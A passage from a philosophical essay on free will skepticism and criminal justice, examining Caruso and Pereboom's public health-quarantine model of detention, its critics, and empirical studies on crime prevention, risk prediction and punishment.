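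Knight requires any responsibility that justifies unequal shares to concern past acts and reflect autonomous agency. He calls this a "grey box" because it specifies something about responsibility without settling on a complete account of it. The requirement rules out an influence account, on which an engineer is responsible for her work because paying her more will get more out of her. Knight argues that if "responsible" just means that rewarding her would have good effects, the word adds nothing to consequentialism, and a theory that uses it this way no longer treats people according to what they have actually done.

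In an invented example, two workers who share their income equally get 30 units each. If the more skilled worker is offered a bonus as an incentive, she works harder and gets 50, while the other gets 35. A consequentialist who counts total income will prefer the bonus. So would John Rawls, who allowed inequalities that make the worst-off better off. But a luck egalitarian who accepts hard determinism has to call the inequality unjust, though she might still tolerate it because the poorer worker gains 5 units.

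The philosopher G. A. Cohen pressed Rawls on why the skilled worker needs the bonus. If she could work just as hard without it but refuses, her choice leaves the poorer worker 5 units worse off. She can't reply that she deserves the money, because Rawls and the hard determinist have both given up that argument. She might say that the extra work exhausts her, or that she has a right to choose her job. Those reasons could justify some extra pay, but neither obviously justifies the whole 15-unit gap. A hard determinist who defends high salaries as incentives would have to find out how much of each salary changes what people do.

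## Treating crime as a public health problem

The indeterminate sentence allowed American officials to lock people up but gave them little reason to release anyone. Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso also want to replace desert with prevention, but they have tried to build in limits taken from the control of infectious disease. In 1907, New York health officials sent Mary Mallon, a cook, to an island in the East River because she carried typhoid and had infected families she worked for. She felt well and did not believe she was a carrier. The officials never had to show that she deserved her confinement, though people still argue about whether the city treated her fairly.

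### Detention without desert

Caruso (2023), in *Rejecting Retributivism*, a summary of his book of the same name, sets out the argument that he takes from Pereboom.

1. Nobody deserves blame or punishment in the basic sense.
2. Many carriers of dangerous diseases are not responsible in any sense for having caught them.
3. The state may still isolate some of them, because people have a right to protect themselves and others from harm.
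4. For similar reasons, the state may detain a dangerous offender who does not deserve it.

The comparison also restricts what the state may do. We don't quarantine people with colds. Caruso's principle of least infringement likewise allows only the least restrictive measure that protects other people. If an ankle tag and a night-time curfew would keep Karl out of his neighbours' houses, the state may not send him to prison.

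If the state does detain Karl, Pereboom thinks fairness requires it to try to rehabilitate him, just as a hospital tries to cure the patients it isolates. Under what Caruso calls the principle of normality, Karl should lose only his liberty, so he could still vote, study, see a doctor and telephone his sister. Some people may never be safe to release, but that is no reason to make their lives more miserable than safety requires.

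Norway runs its prisons partly in this way. Its courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges imprison far more people than others. Manudeep Bhuller and colleagues (2020) used this to compare similar defendants, and found that prison cut the chance of reoffending within five years by nearly 30 percentage points. The drop was mainly among people who had been out of work beforehand. The finding supports Caruso's kind of prison, but it counts somewhat against his preference for milder measures, because most defendants who avoided prison got probation, community service or a fine.

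Caruso thinks that preventing crime should come first and detention should be a last resort, just as cities need quarantine only when clean water, vaccination and other preventive measures have failed to stop an outbreak.

### Self-defence and capabilities

A consequentialist could defend all these arrangements by their results. Pereboom and Caruso appeal instead to the right of self-defence, and the difference matters when harming a harmless person would be useful. Suppose the police could prevent a riot by framing an innocent man. In *Retributivism, free will skepticism and the public health-quarantine model*, Caruso rules this out with his conflict resolution principle. The principle allows the state to limit a person's liberty only to defend people against a threat that he poses, only in proportion to that threat, and only by the least restrictive means. The innocent man is not the source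 of the riot, so the police may not frame him. They also may not threaten an offender's family to keep the offender in order.

Farina, Lavazza and Levin (2023), in *Pushing the boundaries of the quarantine model*, argue that the model still relies on consequentialism. Forecasts of crime are uncertain, so to protect everyone else, the state will detain some people who would never have offended again. But ordinary self-defence relies on probabilities too. If a stranger runs at you with a knife, you may knock him down, even though he might be an actor rehearsing a scene. It is harder to say how likely and how serious a harm must be before years of detention count as defence, because the right of self-defence doesn't specify a threshold.

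Caruso's second foundation is a theory of social justice. On the capabilities approach, which the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed, we should judge a society by what its members are able to do and be. Giving a woman a bicycle won't help her get about if there are no paved roads, or if custom forbids women to ride. In *The Public Health-Quarantine Model*, Caruso names six things that a decent life requires: health, reasoning, self-determination, attachment to other people, personal security and respect. Justice requires that everyone have enough of each. Karl's burglary took away some of his neighbour's security, and a violent home may have left Karl short of several of the six. Caruso therefore holds that criminal justice includes reducing the inequalities that cause crime.

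### Is doubt about free will enough?

Caruso makes six arguments against retributivism, and only one of them requires the conclusion that nobody has free will. The most ambitious of the others requires only doubt about whether anyone has free will, and Caruso (2020) sets it out in five steps in *Justice without Retribution*.

1. Legal punishment harms people, often severely, and the justification for such harm must meet a high standard of proof.
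2. Retributivists justify the harm by assuming that offenders deserve to suffer in the basic sense.
3. If the case for this assumption does not meet the standard, retributive punishment is seriously wrong, at least on the face of it.
4. The case does not meet the standard, because both libertarian and compatibilist accounts face powerful objections that nobody has resolved.
5. Therefore retributive punishment is seriously wrong, at least on the face of it.

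His standard is proof beyond reasonable doubt. A jury that thinks Karl probably broke in must acquit him. It would be odd to demand near certainty about who was in the house but accept a balance of probabilities about whether anyone can deserve prison. On this argument, McKenna's reasons for being unsure about Professor Plum do not help a retributivist, because retributive punishment is wrong if we are unsure whether anyone can deserve it.

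The legal philosopher Raff Donelson objects that if the state has a duty to give wrongdoers what they deserve, failing to punish them might also be a serious wrong. Caruso (2023) answers in *Preemptive Incapacitation, Victim's Rights, Desert, and Respect for Persons* that most retributivists today think desert permits punishment without requiring it.

Michael Corrado, a legal philosopher who is himself a skeptic about free will, applies Caruso's argument to Caruso's own proposal. In *Criminal Quarantine and the Burden of Proof*, Corrado (2019) says that anyone who wants to quarantine all offenders must show, to a similarly high standard, that no human being ever acts freely, and he thinks nobody has. Caruso can reply that you may defend yourself against an attacker whether or not he has free will, so the state may detain a dangerous Karl in either case. This is a good reply on whether to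 detain Karl, but a weaker one on how long to hold him. If Karl does have free will, he may have a fair complaint against a state that holds him for ten years when he deserved two. Someone unsure about desert should try to avoid wronging him either way, by holding him no longer than protection requires and no longer than he would deserve if anyone deserved anything.

Caruso's remaining arguments would apply even if people did deserve punishment. Courts establish legal guilt, which may not match how blameworthy somebody is. Officials almost never know enough about an offender to work out what he deserves, and prejudice affects how seriously people take a crime and how much punishment they think fits it. Caruso adds that retributive punishment does little to reform anyone.

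### The causes of crime, and a trial in Liberia

Caruso says the causes of crime include poverty, mental illness, homelessness, poor schooling, abuse, exposure to violence, addiction and unhealthy surroundings. He wants to tackle crime and ill health together because these conditions also make people ill. He counts the criminal justice system among them, since involvement in it can damage people's health.

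The evidence that changing these conditions would reduce crime is mixed. Amir Sariaslan and colleagues (2014) studied more than half a million children in Sweden, where young people from the poorest fifth of families were nearly seven times as likely to be convicted of a violent crime as those from the richest fifth. The connection disappeared when they compared siblings and cousins who had grown up on different incomes, so something else about these families, perhaps genetic, seems to explain the difference. But Manasi Deshpande and Michael Mueller-Smith (2022) found that money did matter for young disabled Americans who lost their cash benefits at 18 after a change in the rules. Losing the benefits led to about 20 per cent more criminal charges over the next two decades, mainly for crimes that bring in money.

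Christopher Blattman, Julian Jamison and Margaret Sheridan tested a more direct method in Monrovia, Liberia. They recruited 999 men whom they judged at high risk of crime and violence, many of them already living by theft or drug dealing. They assigned the men by lottery to receive eight weeks of group therapy, a $200 grant, both or neither. In therapy, the men practised controlling their tempers, planning ahead and behaving like ordinary members of society. Therapy alone and cash alone each reduced crime at first, but the effects had faded after a year. The men who received both were still committing much less crime than those who received neither.

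The researchers, joined by Sebastian Chaskel, reported on the same men ten years later, in 2023. Drug selling, theft and robbery were about half as common among those who had received both therapy and cash as among those who had received neither. Therapy alone had a smaller and less certain effect. The grant had raised incomes for only a few months, so the researchers think it helped mainly by giving the men time to practise what they had learned.

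The findings rely on the men's own reports of their conduct, and men who had learned to present themselves as respectable may have admitted to fewer offences. Even so, a difference this large after ten years is impressive for such a short programme. It also suggests that Caruso's programme would have to do more than hand out money, at least for adults who already live by crime.

### Predicting violence

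Caruso wants governments to use data about risk to decide where prevention is most needed, but not to detain people who have committed no crime. Detention based on risk could hold far more harmless people than dangerous ones, even if the test were fairly accurate. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 young men in a city will commit serious violence, and that a test correctly classifies 80 per cent of them and 80 per cent of the others. It flags 400 dangerous men (0.8 × 500) and 1,900 harmless ones (0.2 × 9,500). If the city locked up everyone flagged, it would hold nearly five harmless men for each dangerous one and still miss 100 dangerous men.

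The same test does better with people who have already been violent. If 400 of 1,000 violent offenders would offend again, it flags 320 of them and 120 of the others, so 73 per cent of those flagged are dangerous. This is a good reason to wait for a crime before detaining anyone, though 120 people who would not offend again would still be detained. Doctors do much better, as Farina and colleagues point out, because they can release a patient with confidence after testing him for a virus or waiting for the incubation period to end, while no test shows that a burglar has stopped being dangerous.

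McCormick (2023), in *Comments on Gregg Caruso's Rejecting Retributivism*, asks how Caruso can justify his ban on detaining people before they commit a crime. The usual reason for not locking up innocent people is that they have done nothing to deserve it. But if nobody deserves anything, the same is true of everyone, including murderers.

Caruso replies that "innocent" can also mean that a person did not commit the crime. The distinction protects someone the police arrest by mistake, since he poses no threat. It doesn't protect the 400 dangerous men, who have committed no crime but do pose a threat. To protect them, Caruso appeals to the right to liberty, the danger that governments would misuse such a power, the intrusiveness of the tests and the number of false alarms. He also adopts Jean Floud and Warren Young's proposal that everyone without a conviction should have a presumption of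 harmlessness, like the presumption of innocence at trial.

Part of this defence depends on the tests being inaccurate. If a test were right about 99 per cent of dangerous men and 99 per cent of harmless men, it would flag 495 dangerous men and 95 harmless ones, so about 84 per cent of those flagged would be dangerous. The false alarms would then be a much weaker objection.

Caruso accepts one exception, a hypothetical case in which somebody has secretly given a man a drug that makes him virtually certain to murder at least one person within a week. There is no antidote, and the man is too strong to control just by watching him. Caruso would lock him up until the drug wears off, and says every retributivist he has asked would do the same. He argues that this is justified because the murder is nearly certain and because the drug has taken away the man's ability to respond to reasons, as some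 severe mental illnesses do. A competent adult might still change his mind, so we should try to persuade him and leave him free to choose.

This is a more lasting reason than the inaccuracy of tests, but it departs from the quarantine model, since we isolate competent carriers of dangerous diseases before they infect anyone. Caruso can point out that we don't isolate everyone with HIV, because people with HIV can take precautions. Mary Mallon lost her liberty a second time because she went back to cooking. On this version of the comparison, we may detain competent people only once their conduct shows that they won't take care. Many threats would count, and posting a video to announce that you will attack a school is probably already a crime.

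### How long, and on what conditions

Corrado also worries that quarantine sets no limit on how long someone can be detained. If Karl is still dangerous after treatment, the state may keep him indefinitely, however minor his crime. Caruso would set a maximum of about 20 years for the most dangerous violent offenders. The state could extend this in exceptional cases, but would have to prove at regular intervals that the person was still a serious threat. Norway has a similar arrangement. Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people there in 2011, received 21 years, and the courts can extend this by five years at a time for as long as he remains dangerous.

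Caruso also doubts that the retributivist rule of proportion, which matches the punishment to the wrong, protects people as well as Corrado thinks. When he wrote, one in seven American prisoners was serving a life sentence or a term they could not expect to outlive, and there is no agreed scale for judging which of those sentences are out of proportion. He cites a report by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, which found that 39 per cent of American prisoners were imprisoned with little benefit to public safety. People tend to give up crime as they age, so his model would release many elderly prisoners whom a retributivist might keep in prison.

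This makes it plausible that fewer people would be in prison under Caruso's model, but Corrado is also asking what an individual can count on. A fixed term gives Karl a release date that doesn't depend on what a psychologist thinks of him. Caruso's 20-year maximum wouldn't help a burglar who might otherwise have served three years. A separate maximum for each crime would protect him, but Caruso would then have to accept that the state must sometimes release people who are still dangerous.

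McCormick raises a similar problem about treatment. People with psychopathy commit a disproportionate share of violent crime, and Caruso recommends research into therapies for them, including neurofeedback, which trains patients to change their own brain activity. McCormick says that respecting people's dignity includes respecting their choices about their own minds, and that someone whose only alternative is a lifetime of detention has no real choice. Caruso answers that he would not detain anyone for a diagnosis alone, and that patients should keep the right to refuse. He compares this to a school, which may not force a child to take medication for attention deficit disorder but may exclude him for disruptive behaviour. The comparison is reassuring about people who are free, but less so about someone already in detention, who may have to accept the therapy before anyone will call him safe.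 A release date would help him too, because he could refuse the therapy without risking detention for life.

### What victims can ask for

In McCormick's example, a student called Brock drugs and sexually assaults Aaliyah, a first-year student at the same small college, and is convicted. The judge might free him after deciding that he has learned his lesson from the trial and is no longer a danger. Or Brock might spend a year in a prison like Norway's Bastøy, with tennis and a private beach, and then return to the college. He and Aaliyah study the same small subject, so she cannot avoid him and may have to leave. McCormick thinks the public health model protects Brock's dignity to the detriment of Aaliyah's.

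Caruso expects that the state would detain Brock. He cites a study of 53 campuses in which repeat offenders had committed more than 87 per cent of sexual assaults involving alcohol. Brock would stay in detention after a year if he were still dangerous, and if he were released, the state could ban him from the college to protect Aaliyah. Caruso denies that victims have a right to see offenders suffer. He adds that retributivism would not give them that right either, because it concerns what the offender deserves, not what the victim wants.

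The ban on returning to college is the most useful of these replies because it answers Aaliyah's practical complaint. Even if Brock is harmless, though, she may still want a public statement that he wronged her. A judge who rejects desert can make that statement as moral protest, and can order him to pay for what she has lost. But Caruso has nothing to offer Aaliyah if she thinks that only Brock's suffering would show that the court takes her seriously.

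### People who will kill only once

Vitaly Kaloev, a Russian architect, lost his wife and two children when two aircraft collided over southern Germany in 2002. In 2004 he killed Peter Nielsen, the air traffic controller he held responsible. Kaloev had no criminal record before the killing and committed no further crimes after his release from prison. Farina and colleagues argue that a man like this is no longer dangerous once he has had his revenge, so under the quarantine model the state would have to let him go. If potential avengers knew this, the law would do little to deter them.

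Kaloev is a poor example of someone punishment would deter, because he killed Nielsen despite the prospect of prison. A better example would be a man who is considering murdering his rich aunt for her house and has no other relatives to inherit from. Pereboom might say that anyone willing to kill for a house is also dangerous to other people. That is often true, but if detention depends on evidence of risk, there must be evidence that this man is dangerous to others.

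Pereboom accepts fines and short prison terms. Farina and colleagues doubt that these would stop someone set on revenge, and object that with them the model would contain the kind of punishment it was supposed to replace. Caruso rejects such penalties. He thinks that detaining people in self-defence will deter others anyway, and that the state should not seek further deterrence.

Criminologists generally find that the chance of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence, which gives Caruso's view some support. But the aunt's nephew might expect no sentence at all, even if caught. Pereboom's penalties therefore seem necessary, and Hart's requirement of a fair opportunity to obey the law could limit them without appealing to desert. However, they would be punishments, which quarantine alone could not justify.

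### Funishment

Saul Smilansky argues that hard determinists face a much worse problem with deterrence. In a 2011 review for Jotwell, the legal scholar Kimberly Ferzan retells his argument, which comes to this:

1. If hard determinism is true, no offender deserves any hardship.
2. Society must still keep dangerous offenders apart from everyone else, and it does so for its own benefit.
3. Anyone who imposes a serious hardship on people who do not deserve it, for other people's benefit, must fully compensate them.
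4. Therefore places of detention must be as secure as prisons but otherwise as pleasant as five-star hotels.
5. Such places would deter hardly anyone, so more people would commit crimes and society would have to detain more of them.
6. Therefore a society that acted on hard determinism would have more and more crime at greater and greater cost, and law-abiding people would come to hate offenders even more.

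Smilansky calls this kind of detention "funishment", and concludes that hard determinism defeats itself in practice. He doesn't claim that this makes it false.

In *Skepticism and Sanction*, Levy (2012) argues that skeptics do not owe offenders full compensation, and that even full compensation would cost far less than Smilansky thinks. The existing system is also expensive. In *Less Blame, Less Crime*, Levy adds that punishing fewer people, and much less harshly, would probably have better results at a lower overall cost.

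An objection is better aimed at the third step than the fifth, because the fifth follows from the third almost by definition. If compensation is full, a detainee is no worse off than if he had stayed free, so detention deters nobody. Partial compensation would leave some deterrence, because most of us would not give up our families and jobs to live in a comfortable building that we could never leave.

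In *Free Will Denialism as a Dangerous Gamble*, Smilansky (2024) defends the demand by arguing that desert is what justifies departing from a moral baseline on which we treat everyone as innocent. If nobody can become guilty, the baseline applies to everyone, and treating an offender worse than other people is always unjust. But we don't apply this standard to carriers of disease. A state that isolates people during an epidemic should feed them, treat them and replace their wages, but few would say it must make them glad to be there. Karl, like a carrier, is the source of the danger, which may be a reason for him to bear part of the burden of containing it even if he couldn't help becoming dangerous. A hard determinist who says this must still accept that Karl is owed much more than prisons now provide.

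Voters might be reluctant to accept even a modest version of the model. *The Bell Tolls for Folk Psychology* (2025) asks whether societies are ready for it, given how much the criminal law in English-speaking countries still relies on everyday beliefs about free will and willpower.

### Corrado's short, harsh sentences

Lemos (2024), in *Free Will Skepticism, Quarantine, and Corrections*, describes Corrado's proposal to replace punishment with "correction". Under this proposal, the state could detain a competent adult only for breaking a clearly stated law or showing a clear intention to harm someone. The criminal code would fix a minimum and a maximum term for each crime. First offenders would serve short terms and repeat offenders longer ones, in deliberately harsh conditions. At the end of the term, the state would release offenders whether or not they had reformed.

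Corrado thinks harshness is essential to correction, as blows are to boxing, because the hardship teaches the offender that he faces more of the same if he breaks the law again. Surgery is different, since a surgeon would gladly avoid cutting if there were another way to cure the patient. The corrected offender can decide for himself whether to change, which Corrado regards as more respectful than holding him until a psychologist approves of him. Since nobody deserves this treatment, the state should pay offenders for their lost freedom, as it pays people when it takes their land for a road.

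These two features work against each other. If the payment makes up for everything the offender has suffered, correction has the same problem as funishment. If it doesn't, the state is deliberately inflicting undeserved suffering and needs strong evidence that this does some good. M. Keith Chen and Jesse Shapiro (2007) compared American federal prisoners whose scores fell just above or below the cut-off for a stricter prison. Those in harsher conditions were no less likely to reoffend, and may have been more likely to.

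Corrado claims that rational, well-informed people would choose his system over quarantine because it gives the state less power. Lemos doubts this, arguing that quarantine should protect the public better because the state would not have to release people who were still dangerous. Most of us will never be detained, and those who are would live comfortably, see their families and leave once the state could no longer show that they were a threat. Corrado's system can go wrong too, since juries convict innocent people, who would then suffer harsh conditions. To prevent abuse of quarantine, Lemos suggests leaving decisions about release to health professionals independent of the state.

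The record of indeterminate sentences makes this last suggestion less convincing. Psychiatrists did not protect Edward McNeil in Maryland, and doctors can be as afraid as parole boards of releasing the wrong person. People who expect never to be detained may also happily accept vague limits on how long others are held. But someone who imagined being Karl would probably want both Caruso's living conditions and Corrado's fixed maximum, which a state could offer together.

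### Desert as a limit

Lemos suspects that these difficulties give us reason to reconsider belief in free will, or at least to go on acting as if people had it. Many compatibilists would agree that desert is valuable as a limit on punishment. On this view, sometimes called weak retributivism, the state may punish Karl only if he deserves it and only as much as he deserves, but it also needs another purpose, such as protecting his neighbours. Caruso leaves this view out of his 2020 argument because most leading retributivists think desert alone is enough to justify punishment.

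Compatibilists can easily explain several judgments that Caruso has trouble accounting for. The 2,300 men flagged by the test have done nothing to deserve detention, however accurate the test becomes. A shoplifter does not deserve 20 years, even if he will certainly steal again. The man who kills his aunt deserves punishment, so the state may use him to deter others without showing that he is still dangerous.

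Hard determinists can reach much the same results by other means. They can forbid detention before a crime, cap the penalty for each offence and announce modest penalties in advance, all because people need to be able to plan their lives and be protected from abuse by officials. But they have to argue for each limit separately, and a frightened public may give up a limit more readily if it rests on the risk of official abuse than if it rests on what a person deserves. Smilansky makes this kind of point when he describes the idea that the innocent must not be harmed as a safeguard against the temptation to use people.

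How well the idea of desert protects offenders from excessive punishment depends on whether people agree about what offenders deserve. Belief in desert did not stop American courts from giving Terry Nichols, an accomplice in the Oklahoma City bombing, 161 life sentences. A compatibilist who wants desert to restrain the state therefore needs a scale of penalties as much as a hard determinist does, and the two might well agree on what those penalties should be.

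The compatibilist and the hard determinist would still disagree about why Karl must go free when his term ends. Suppose he has served the maximum for burglary and tells a guard as he leaves that he means to burgle another house. The compatibilist says that he has had all the punishment he deserved. The hard determinist says that a state able to hold people after their sentences end would be more dangerous than Karl. Both can accept the police watching him, and arresting him if he starts trying to get into houses.
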